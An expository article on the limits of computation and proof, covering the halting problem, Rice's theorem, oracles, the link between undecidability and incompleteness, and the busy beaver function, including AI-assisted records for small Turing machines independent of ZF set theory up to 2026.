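The proof assumes nothing about how *halts* works, so for every candidate it produces a case on which that candidate fails. A tester that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none can't give an answer for its own version of *opposite*, because either answer would be wrong. *Opposite* therefore waits forever for an answer. A person who knows that the tester never errs can work this out and add the correct answer, that *opposite* never stops, to the tester as a special case. But the improved tester is a new program, with a new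 *opposite* on which it fails.

The function that assigns 1 to each halting combination of program and input, and 0 to every other, still exists. In a 1965 letter to *The Computer Journal*, the programming-language pioneer Christopher Strachey gave a proof like the one above and wrongly concluded that the function "cannot exist". H. G. ApSimon replied that it exists by definition, since every program either stops or doesn't. In a blog post about the exchange, egdaylight agrees with ApSimon and writes that Strachey should have concluded only that the function is not computable.

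### What Turing proved in 1936

Turing's 1936 paper contains neither this proof nor the word "halt", although textbooks usually credit the proof to it. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) compares the paper with what people say about it. Turing wanted machines to run forever, because he used them to print the endless digits of real numbers such as π. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits, and his main theorem is that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free.

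Turing thought that the shortest proof, which swaps the digits on the diagonal, might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave one without the swap. Suppose a tester for circle-freeness exists. We can then use it to build a machine H that tests the numbers of all machines in order and copies the first digit of the first circle-free machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. H always finds another digit to copy, so it is circle-free. Eventually H reaches its own number. The tester classifies H as circle-free, so H has to copy a digit of its own output that it has not yet printed. It cannot compute that digit without already having it, so it gets stuck and prints nothing more. H is therefore not circle-free, which is a contradiction.

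From this Turing derived a second result, that no machine can tell whether a given machine M ever prints the symbol 0. Suppose some tester could. For each k, let Mₖ be M with its first k zeros replaced by another symbol. We could then build a machine that tests M, M₁, M₂ and so on, and prints 0 if it finds one that never prints 0. This new machine never prints 0 exactly when M prints infinitely many zeros, so applying the tester to it would tell us whether M does. The same method works for the symbol 1. Together, the two tests would tell us whether M prints infinitely many digits, which the first theorem rules out.

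The second result answered Hilbert's decision problem. Turing showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of basic logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore decide which machines ever print 0. No method can do that, so no method can decide which formulas are provable. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier without using machines.

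Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar halting argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, concludes that crediting Turing with the theorem is incorrect, and notes that a machine can print a 0 without ever stopping, or stop without printing one. Hamkins and Nenu consider it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because halting questions and printing questions are so easy to translate into each other. To turn a halting question into a printing question, one changes the program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops and at no other time. To go the other way, one makes the program stop as soon as it prints the symbol. Lucas also accepts that the two problems are equally hard, so the disagreement is only about credit.

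### The half that an algorithm can do

One half of the halting problem is easy: run the program, and answer yes if it stops. This is correct for every program that stops, but for any other program it never gives an answer. The set of halting programs is therefore listable, by the same method of rounds as the solvable equations. In the version that Poonen describes, every round takes in one more program and allows each program one more step than the round before, and any program that has stopped by then goes on the list. (Each program here starts without any input.)

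No program can list all the programs that never stop. If one could, anyone could decide the halting problem by running that list alongside the list of programs that do stop and waiting for a given program to appear on one of them. Post stated the general rule that a set of whole numbers is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement can be listed by a program.

Some endless programs are easy to recognise. If a machine returns to an earlier combination of state, position and tape, it will repeat forever, and a program monitoring it can detect this. The difficulty comes from programs that never stop and never repeat. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem by trying larger and larger numbers. It never stops, but running it could not establish this, and nobody could be sure until Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in 1994.

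### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that almost every general question about what programs do is undecidable, not just whether they halt. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

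The proof turns a tester for the property into a tester for halting. Consider a program that never outputs anything, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Choose some program g that does have it. To find out whether p stops on input x, write a new program q that, on any input n, does the following:

1. Run p on x and ignore the result.
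2. Run g on n and output whatever g outputs.

If p stops on x, q gives the same outputs as g, so it has the property. If p never stops on x, q never gets past the first step, so it outputs nothing and lacks the property. An algorithm that could always test for the property could therefore always tell whether p stops on x, which no algorithm can do.

One example is whether a program outputs 7 for at least one input. The programs that do are listable, because one can run each program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. Another example is whether a program never outputs anything. Rice proved that the programs with this property are not even listable.

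The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page, or about what the program does in a limited time, such as whether it stops within a thousand steps. An algorithm can answer these by reading the text or running the program for a thousand steps.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out settling a particular one. Rice wrote that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, Wiles's proof settles what the Fermat program will do. Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs whose behaviour is easier to predict. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, every program in it stops, but some computable functions, including Ackermann's, have no program in that language.

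Even in this restricted language, some questions about programs remain undecidable. For any program p, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and outputs 7 if p has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This new program always stops, and it outputs 7 for some n exactly if p stops. So no algorithm can tell, for every program in the language, whether there is an n for which it outputs 7.

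### Oracles

Adding axioms does not remove this limit. However strong the axioms are, a search through the proofs of a formal system is still a program, so the argument about *opposite* applies to it too. A device that simply supplied the answers would remove the limit.

Turing imagined such a device in his 1939 paper on chains of stronger systems. He called it an oracle and did not explain how it works, beyond saying that "it cannot be a machine". His oracle answers questions of the form "for every number x, is there a number y such that x and y pass this mechanical check?" One such question is whether a machine is circle-free, meaning that for every x there is a step y by which the machine has printed x digits. Today the usual starting point is a weaker oracle that answers only halting questions.

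A program with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program stops, but it cannot decide the same question about programs that use the oracle. If an oracle program could, then a new version of *opposite*, also an oracle program, could do the reverse of whatever this tester predicts, and running it on its own text would lead to the same contradiction as before. Programs with an oracle for this second halting problem cannot decide a third, the one about programs like themselves, and so on without end. Turing proved the corresponding result for his own oracle, that no machine equipped with it can tell which machines of this kind are circle-free.

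Post used the term "degree of unsolvability" for how hard an undecidable problem is. Two problems have the same degree if a solution to either would give a solution to the other. The halting and printing problems both have the first degree in the series of halting problems, and the problem of whether an ordinary machine M is circle-free has the second. A solution to the second halting problem would settle whether M is circle-free, because we can write an oracle program that never stops exactly if M is circle-free. The program uses its oracle to check, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, whether M ever prints n digits, and stops at the first n for which M does not. Turing's main theorem of 1936 showed that this harder problem was undecidable, so it was weaker than the halting theorem.

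There are also degrees between the levels. In 1944, Post asked whether a listable set could be undecidable yet easier than the halting problem. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the mid-1950s that such sets exist.

No oracle makes every function computable. A program that uses an oracle is still a finite text, so all the programs that use a given oracle can be put in one list. Cantor's argument again produces a function that none of them computes.

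## How the two limits are linked, and where they come apart

Turing wrote in 1936 that his answer to the decision problem was "quite different from the well-known results of Gödel". But Peter Smith notes in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem* that Turing's methods also give a new proof of incompleteness, which Turing did not mention. Kleene connected the two limits in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943), and Post extended the connection a year later. If no algorithm answers every question in a family, then any sound formal system that can express the questions can neither prove nor refute infinitely many of them. The converse fails, because a statement can be independent of a system even though an algorithm answers every question in its family.

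### The linking theorem

Take a family of yes-or-no questions and a formal system T that meet two conditions:

- A program can turn each question into a statement in the language of T.
- If T proves the statement, the answer to the question is yes, and if T refutes it, the answer is no.

A sound system meets the second condition as long as the translation is faithful. In Poonen's formulation of the theorem, if the family is undecidable, infinitely many of these statements are independent of T.

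The proof uses a search through all possible proofs. If the answer to Hilbert's first question had been yes, the same search would have answered his second. Suppose that T proves or refutes every statement in the family. Then translating a question into a statement and searching for a proof or refutation of it always gives the right answer. This is an algorithm for the family, but the family has none, so at least one statement must be independent of T.

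Suppose that only seventeen of the statements are independent. A program could then store the right answers for those seventeen and use the search for the rest. Such a program exists even if nobody knows which answers are right, so the family would again have an algorithm. The same argument works for any finite number, so infinitely many statements are independent.

Researchers in other fields apply the theorem directly to their own problems. Physicists describe certain states of a grid of particles with a small array of numbers, repeated at every site. In *Computational complexity of PEPS zero testing*, Scarpa, Molnár and colleagues (2018) proved that no algorithm can tell from the array whether the resulting state is zero on grids of every size. With the theorem, a short note was enough to add that any given set of axioms leaves infinitely many of these cases open.

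*On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) applies the theorem to machine learning. A hypothesis class is a set of candidate rules for sorting items into two kinds. It is learnable if some method, given enough labelled examples, will very probably pick a rule almost as accurate as the best one in the class. If each class is given as a program that lists its rules, and some of these classes are learnable and others are not, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine from the program whether a class is learnable. It follows that, if everything ZFC proves about whole numbers is true, there are infinitely many classes whose learnability ZFC can neither prove nor refute.

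### Incompleteness from the halting problem

"Program p halts on input x" is a statement about whole numbers, because it is equivalent to saying that some number codes a complete record of the run. A machine can write out this statement for any p and x. Because the halting problem is undecidable, infinitely many of these statements are independent of any sound system that contains basic arithmetic. This is Gödel's first theorem for sound systems. The proof does not need the diagonal lemma, because the proof that the halting problem is undecidable already contains a diagonal argument.

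This proof does not identify a particular independent statement. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, gives a more direct proof that identifies one. It uses a program m that takes the text of a program x and searches T's proofs for one showing that x never halts when run on its own text. If m finds one, it halts. Suppose T proves that m never halts when run on its own text. Then m, run on its own text, eventually finds that proof and halts. T can check the record of that run, so T also proves that m halts, and T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof, and m searches forever. The statement that m never halts on its own text is then true, but T cannot prove it. To show that T cannot refute it either, Avigad needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, as Gödel did for G.

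The second incompleteness theorem follows. If T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, it proves that Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, implies that m never halts on its own text. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that m never halts on its own text, which a consistent T cannot do.

Kleene emphasised that a single fixed family of questions is enough to show that every such system leaves some question unanswered. He imagined an "omniscient number theorist" who can see infinitely many facts at once and uses this ability to design a formal system much stronger than any people could devise. Even this system is incomplete for that family if its rules are explicit and it proves only truths, because the argument does not depend on where the axioms came from.

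Post showed how much of a family a system can miss. He built a set S by running every listing program at once and, for each i, adding to S the first number above 2i that program i prints. A program can carry out this construction, so S is listable. For every n, at least half of the numbers up to 2n stay out of S, because only the first n − 1 programs can contribute a number that small. But any program i that lists an infinite set eventually prints a number above 2i, which goes into S, so no infinite listable set lies entirely outside S.

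A sound system can prove "n is not in S" for only finitely many numbers n, because those numbers form a listable set outside S. Infinitely many statements of this form are true, so every sound system leaves all but finitely many of them unproved.

As with consistency statements, one can keep finding truths that a sound system misses and adding them as axioms. Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". His theorem supports this less directly than he suggested, because each step is mechanical, but it does show that no single program can complete the process.

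### Independent halting statements

If a program halts, the record of its run is finite, and T can prove that each step is correct. T therefore proves every true statement that a program halts. So if "this program halts" is independent of T, the program runs forever. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a program that searches for a counterexample halts only if the conjecture is false. A proof that PA can neither prove nor refute the conjecture would also prove the conjecture, because PA could refute it if a counterexample existed.

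Poonen gives an example with polynomial equations. No algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, and the proof of this uses the halting problem. It follows that if ZFC is consistent and everything it proves about whole numbers is true, one could in principle write down a particular equation for which ZFC neither proves nor refutes that a solution exists. That equation has no solution, because if it had one, substituting the numbers and calculating would prove it in ZFC.

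This argument assumes that ZFC is consistent and right about whole numbers. ZFC can prove that if this assumption holds, the equation has no solution. But by the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove the assumption, so the argument does not give a ZFC proof that the equation has no solution.

If the statement that a program halts on every input is independent of PA, we can't tell from this alone whether the statement is true. For example, one program ignores its input and searches for a contradiction in PA. It never halts, so the statement is false, but PA can't refute it because that would amount to proving Con(PA). Another program runs the Goodstein sequence for its input until it reaches 0. The statement that this program halts on every input is also independent of PA, but it is true.

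### Single statements and the continuum hypothesis

The linking theorem derives independent statements from an undecidable family. The reverse inference, from an independent statement to the nonexistence of some algorithm, fails for a single statement, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer. If ZFC is consistent, for example, it cannot prove that it is, but the program that prints "yes" still correctly answers whether it is. Post wrote in a footnote that although every finite set is decidable, whether anyone can find out what its members are is "a question for a theory of proof".

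The independence of the continuum hypothesis from ZFC has even less to do with computation. Every independent statement that comes from the halting problem is about whole numbers, while the continuum hypothesis is about infinite sets of real numbers. Some models of ZFC, which are structures in which all its axioms are true, contain exactly the ordinary whole numbers. Cohen's method can start from such a model and build others with the same whole numbers, with the hypothesis true in some and false in others. Every program does the same thing in all of them. So even with an oracle for the halting problem, or a complete list of the truths of arithmetic, ZFC could not settle the hypothesis.

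Sterkenburg uses this difference to compare two results about learning. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem that is solvable if and only if a weak version of the continuum hypothesis is true, so ZFC can neither prove nor refute that it is solvable. They attributed this to a definition of learning that allows methods no algorithm can carry out. In 2020 Ben-David and four co-authors wrote that requiring an algorithm would have ruled out such results. Sterkenburg's infinitely many independent cases show that it does not, but their independence is milder, because such a statement can be true in one model of ZFC and false in another only if at least one of the models contains extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. Most people who work on the foundations of mathematics think that these statements are still definitely true or false, but they disagree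 much more about whether the continuum hypothesis is.

If, as Feferman suspected, there is no fact about whether the continuum hypothesis is true, then neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to print. This would be because the question has no right answer, not because the answer is too hard to compute.

### Decidable families with independent members

The converse of the linking theorem can fail even when infinitely many statements are independent. Let T be a sound system, and for each whole number n take the statement "T is consistent and n is even". When n is even, the statement is equivalent to Con(T), so it is independent of T. Yet an algorithm can determine whether each statement is true by checking whether n is even.

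A version of the converse is true, but it must cover every sound system. If an algorithm correctly answers every question in a family about whole numbers, its answers can serve as axioms. A program can list these axioms by running the algorithm on each question in turn, and they are all true, so they form a sound system that settles the whole family. So a family is undecidable exactly when every sound system leaves at least one of its members open. Independence from PA or ZFC is much weaker, because it concerns only one system.

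### Goodstein sequences

A program can halt on every input even though a given system cannot prove this about it. Smith traces a general argument for this to a paper that Kleene published in 1936, and Avigad gives a short version. Go through the proofs of a sound system T and pick out those that prove, of some program, that it halts on every input. Let k₀, k₁, k₂ and so on be the functions that these programs compute. Define

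s(x) = kₓ(x) + 1.

We compute s(5) by finding the proof that belongs to k₅, running its program on input 5, and adding 1. This method works for every input because T is sound, so the program halts. But s differs from k₀ on input 0, from k₁ on input 1, and so on, so it is not on the list. So although every correct program for s halts on every input, T cannot prove this for any of them.

Goodstein sequences are a natural example. Each step raises the base by 1 and then subtracts 1 from the number. The table shows the whole sequence that starts from 3, and its last column replaces the base with the infinite ordinal ω.

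| Base | Number | Written in that base | Base replaced with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2¹ + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3¹ | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, 3 is the base. Changing it to 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3, which is smaller than the new base, so later base changes don't affect it and the number drops by 1 at every step.

Starting from 4, the sequence begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. The first step changes 2² to 3³, which is 27, and subtracts 1 to get 26, or 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. While the numbers grow, the ordinals shrink. They begin with ω^ω, followed by

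- ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2
- ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1
- ω² × 2 + ω × 2
- ω² × 2 + ω + 5

Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

The function that gives the number of steps for each starting number is therefore computable, because one can run the sequence and count. The family of questions "does the sequence starting from n reach 0?" is decidable, since the answer is always yes. PA proves this answer for each individual n, because the proof only has to record a finite calculation. Only the general law, that the sequence reaches 0 for every n, is independent of PA. As the starting number increases, the number of steps eventually exceeds every function computed by a program that PA can prove to halt on every input. If PA proved the general law, the step-counting function would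 be one of these functions and would have to exceed itself, which is impossible.

### A decidable property that ZFC cannot prove

In the Goodstein example, PA settles every question in the family. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) describes a decidable family of questions about quantum physics, including one where the answer is yes but ZFC cannot prove it. Shiraishi used ChatGPT to establish the decidability result.

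The systems are square grids of L × L sites, each holding a particle with d basic states. One fixed rule assigns an energy to each pair of horizontal neighbours, and another assigns an energy to each pair of vertical neighbours. The lowest energy either rule can assign is zero. A grid is "frustration-free" if some joint state of all the particles gives every neighbouring pair zero energy. The question is whether grids of every size are frustration-free.

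For example, suppose d = 2, horizontal neighbours have zero energy only when the left one is 0 and the right one is 1, and vertical neighbours have zero energy in any states. A 2 × 2 grid is frustration-free, because each row can be 0, 1. A 3 × 3 grid is not, because the middle site in a row would have to be 1 for its left neighbour and 0 for its right neighbour. In general, if a grid is frustration-free, so are the smaller grids inside it. A system is therefore frustration-free either at every size or only up to some size.

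Testing any one size is a finite calculation, but a system that has passed every test so far could still fail at a larger size. Shiraishi proved that for each d there is a cutoff L(d) such that any system that passes at size L(d) passes at every size. The argument has four steps:

1. Two square tables with d² rows and d² columns describe the rules, so a system is a list of 2d⁴ numbers. For d = 2 there are 32.
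2. For each size L, a system passes if and only if certain polynomials in these 2d⁴ numbers are all zero. Larger grids require more polynomials, but the number of variables stays the same.
3. By a theorem that Hilbert published in 1890, any infinite set of polynomials in a fixed number of variables has a finite subset with the same common zeros. Finitely many of the conditions are therefore enough to guarantee all the others.
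4. Those conditions come from finitely many grid sizes. L(d) is the largest of these.

So for each d, the program "test the grid of size L(d)" decides the question. The program is more than a table of answers, because there are infinitely many systems even when d is fixed. But for some fixed values of d, it is undecidable whether a system of the same kind has a gap between its lowest energy and the next.

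The unprovable case uses Wang tiles, which are square tiles with coloured edges. Two tiles fit together if their touching edges have the same colour. For any Turing machine, one can construct a finite set of tiles that covers the infinite plane if and only if the machine never halts. Shiraishi represented each tile as one of a particle's d states and gave each neighbouring pair zero energy if the tiles fit and one unit otherwise. The system is frustration-free at every size if and only if the tiles can cover the plane.

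A machine can search for a contradiction in ZFC and halt if it finds one. ZFC can prove that the statements "the corresponding system is frustration-free" and "ZFC is consistent" are equivalent. So if ZFC is consistent, the system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove that it is.

Let d* be the number of states in this system. There is a correct program for all systems with d* states, which tests a single grid whose size, L(d*), is written into the program. ZFC proves that some cutoff exists, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular number N is a valid cutoff. If it could, adding the calculation at size N would give a ZFC proof that the special system is frustration-free at every size, and therefore a ZFC proof of ZFC's own consistency.

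No algorithm can compute a valid cutoff for every d either. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem. Given any machine, we would construct its tiles, count them to get d, compute the cutoff, and test the grid of that size to learn whether the machine ever halts. Shiraishi also shows that, up to a linear rescaling of d, the cutoffs grow at least as fast as the busy beaver numbers, which outgrow every computable function.

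So the question is decidable for each fixed d, but undecidable when d can vary. For a single question, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is right. Similarly, for each d, one of the programs "test size 2", "test size 3" and so on is right, but no algorithm finds a right one for every d. One true axiom, stating that a certain number is a valid cutoff for d*, would let ZFC settle every system with d* states. But by the linking theorem, no listable set of true axioms can do this for all d.

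Shiraishi calls this a "fundamental distinction" between decidability and provability. The distinction already exists for any single independent statement, but Shiraishi extends it to an infinite family on an ordinary square grid, with one test that works for every member. The physics matters less than the title may suggest, because the unprovable system has only energies of 0 and 1 and behaves like a tiling puzzle, with no specifically quantum effects.

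### Comparing the limits

| | Uncomputability | Unprovability |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A function with infinitely many inputs, or an infinite family of questions | One statement |
| What it is relative to | The definition of an algorithm, and no particular axioms | One formal system |
| What removes it | An oracle, or a narrower family of questions | A stronger system, which can be as simple as the old one with the statement added as an axiom |
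| What remains afterwards | The halting problem for programs that use the oracle | Statements independent of the stronger system, if it is consistent and its axioms are listable |
| Example | Whether a given program halts | The consistency of ZFC, relative to ZFC |

People who confuse uncomputability with unprovability may conclude that if a problem is undecidable, nobody can settle the particular case in front of them. Undecidability means that every algorithm fails on some case, but there is no single case on which they all fail.

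Wang tiles illustrate this. Wang conjectured in 1961 that any set of tiles that can cover the plane can also do so in a repeating pattern. As Poonen explains, this would have given an algorithm for telling which sets cover the plane. For each n in turn, the algorithm would look for a pattern that repeats every n squares, and then for an n × n square that the tiles cannot fill. If the conjecture were true, one of the two searches would always succeed. But Robert Berger proved in 1966 that the tiling problem is undecidable, so some sets must cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Both searches run forever on such a set, yet mathematicians have found some of these sets and proved that they cover the plane, including one with only thirteen tiles.

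The opposite mistake is to infer from a statement's unprovability that no algorithm can give the answer. ZFC cannot prove that Shiraishi's special system is frustration-free, but a program can decide whether any system with d* states is frustration-free by testing a single large enough grid. An independence proof only rules out a derivation from certain axioms. Showing that no algorithm exists takes a separate argument about the whole family of questions, usually a proof that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

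## The busy beaver function, 1962 to 2026

Tibor Radó, a Hungarian-American mathematician, wanted "very simple instances of non-computable functions", and in 1962 he found one in a contest between Turing machines. Each machine has n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and starts on an endless tape of 0s. Some machines run forever. Among those that halt, the one that runs longest wins, and its number of steps, including the last, is the busy beaver number BB(n). Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape, but most later work is about steps.

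One of the best machines with two states has this program:

- In state A, on 0: write 1, move right, enter state B.
- In state A, on 1: write 1, move left, enter state B.
- In state B, on 0: write 1, move left, enter state A.
- In state B, on 1: halt.

The table shows its run, with the scanned square in bold.

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 0 1 **0** |
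| 2 | A | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | A | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 **1** 1 1 |

It halts on the sixth step. Every other two-state machine either halts by then or never halts, so BB(2) = 6.

### Why no program computes BB

No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape, we would compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it would have run longer than any n-state machine that halts, so it would never halt. Solving the blank-tape case is as hard as solving the general problem, because a machine can begin by writing its own input. The same argument rules out a program that only gives an upper bound on BB(n) for every n.

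*The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a second proof, which shows that BB eventually outgrows every computable function f. Suppose a machine with c states computes f. For any n, we can build a larger machine that writes n on the tape, computes f(n), and then idles for more than f(n) steps before halting. Writing n takes only about log n extra states, so for large n the whole machine has fewer than n states. Since it runs for more than f(n) steps, BB(n) is greater than f(n).

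Each value of BB is still a definite number. An n-state program has 2n entries, and each entry is either a halt instruction or a combination of one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n states. That makes (4n + 1)^(2n) possible programs, or 6,561 when n is 2. Because this number is finite, the programs that halt have a largest halting time, which is BB(n). People can therefore still try to find particular values.

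### How the fifth value was proved

BB(1) is 1. Radó and Shen Lin proved that BB(3) is 21. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) is 107, although for the last few machines he relied on reading long printouts of their runs. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting.

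A group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved the fifth busy beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof and the online project behind it, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022. A contributor known only as mxdys assembled the final version in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

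There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in table entries they never use. The project avoided this duplication by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it needed a missing entry. It made one copy for each way of filling in that entry and continued with each copy. It counted machines that differed only in the names of their states as one. This left 181,385,789 machines.

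The machines that halt were easy, because a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. For the others, the project wrote "deciders", programs that each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour and give no answer otherwise. Most deciders look for a set of configurations (the machine's state, its position and the contents of its tape). The set must include the starting configuration and no halting ones, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. If such a set exists, the machine never halts.

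The machine that prints 010101… is a simple example. It starts in a configuration where the scanned square and every square to its right are blank. In both of its states, it responds to a blank square by printing a symbol and moving right, which leads to another configuration of the same kind. So it runs forever, and we know this without following the whole run.

None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed an individual proof. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, so simulating it step by step was infeasible. The proof for another took almost 7,000 lines of Coq. All thirteen run forever, and BB(5) is therefore 47,176,870. Blanchard and colleagues note that Coq's checking also ensures that no machine was overlooked, which a reader could hardly confirm by hand.

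### Six states and Antihydra

The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Nobody can run this machine to the end, but mxdys, who found it in June 2025, could prove that it halts by working out what its loops compute.

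The greater obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which mxdys discovered in June 2024. Its behaviour amounts to a short calculation that starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half of itself, rounding the half down. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The first eight numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and the counter after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10.

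If even and odd numbers came up at random and equally often, the counter would rise by half a unit per round on average. From a height of 1,000, its chance of ever falling to −1 would be less than one in 10^200. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* reports that Antihydra "almost certainly never halts" but that researchers haven't proved it. The sequence isn't random, and nobody knows how to rule out a very long stretch in which odd numbers dominate.

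The Collatz conjecture presents the same kind of difficulty. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Like Antihydra's calculation, this process applies one simple rule to even numbers and another to odd ones, and mathematicians have few tools for predicting the long-run pattern.

Busy beaver researchers call a machine a "cryptid" if nobody knows whether it halts and they believe the question is mathematically hard. They have found several with six states, including a new one in April 2026. The list of undecided machines has shrunk. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2025), listed 1,416 in November 2025, and *TMBR* (2026) reports a clear rise in solved machines in September 2026, largely due to AI solvers.

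Nobody has shown that the standard axioms can't settle whether Antihydra halts. The problem is hard, but it may have an ordinary proof. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that ZF can't settle the question would also show that Antihydra never halts.

### Values that ZF cannot prove

But mathematicians have built larger machines whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. One such machine, with k states, searches all possible ZF proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever.

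Suppose ZF proves "BB(k) = b" for some particular number b. ZF can also verify, by a finite calculation, that the machine is still running after b steps. It follows that the machine never halts, so ZF has proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF can't do that, so it can't prove the value of BB(k).

The same argument works for any explicit upper bound on BB(k), so ZF can't prove one of those either. It also can't prove the value of BB(n) for any n above k, because BB(n) is an upper bound on BB(k). The linking theorem already implies that any sound formal system can't prove some values of BB, and the machine shows that ZF can't prove any of them from BB(k) onward.

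ZF proves that BB(k) is some whole number. But if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent". That system proves that the machine halts and, for each number anyone could write down, that it takes more steps than that. ZF can't rule this out, so it can't prove which number BB(k) is.

Aaronson uses the busy beaver numbers to argue that there are definite facts about arithmetic whatever axioms one adopts. If it is a fact that BB(3) is 21, there should also be a fact about the value of BB(1000), and anyone who disagrees has to say where the facts stop. If only calculated values were facts, BB(5) would have had no value until 2024, even though every five-state machine already either halted or didn't.

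### From 7,910 states to 215

A straightforward construction of the machine that searches ZF would have millions of states. Adam Yedidia's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), gave the first explicit bound, with a machine of 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson reduced this to 7,910 the following year. Their machine searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, and its independence depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman whose proof has not appeared in print. Stefan O'Rear's machines, which followed within weeks, don't need that result because they search directly for a contradiction in the axioms.

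BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then. The table gives a selection.

| States | Date | Found by | Listed use of AI and proof checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None |
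| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | Found with ChatGPT; Ketchersid wrote a Rocq proof with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | Found with ChatGPT; Rocq proof written with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq proof written with Claude |

Some of the savings came from better compilers, which translate a readable program into a Turing machine's table, and others came from simpler axioms. Instead of ZF, the machine can search any system that is consistent exactly when ZF is. Wade, for example, left out the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. The axiom of choice is also unnecessary, because ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run forever.

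In September 2026 a mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), called on AI companies to fund work on the problem. The record halved within seven weeks. The day after the 230-state machine appeared, theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that it searches a theory with what looks like a single pattern of axioms. A Rocq proof is valuable here because an error in a table with hundreds of entries is hard to spot, and we could conclude nothing about ZF from an incorrect machine.

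The record was still 215 in November 2026. That month another contributor used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reports. This doesn't lower the record for ZF, because ZF can prove New Foundations consistent.

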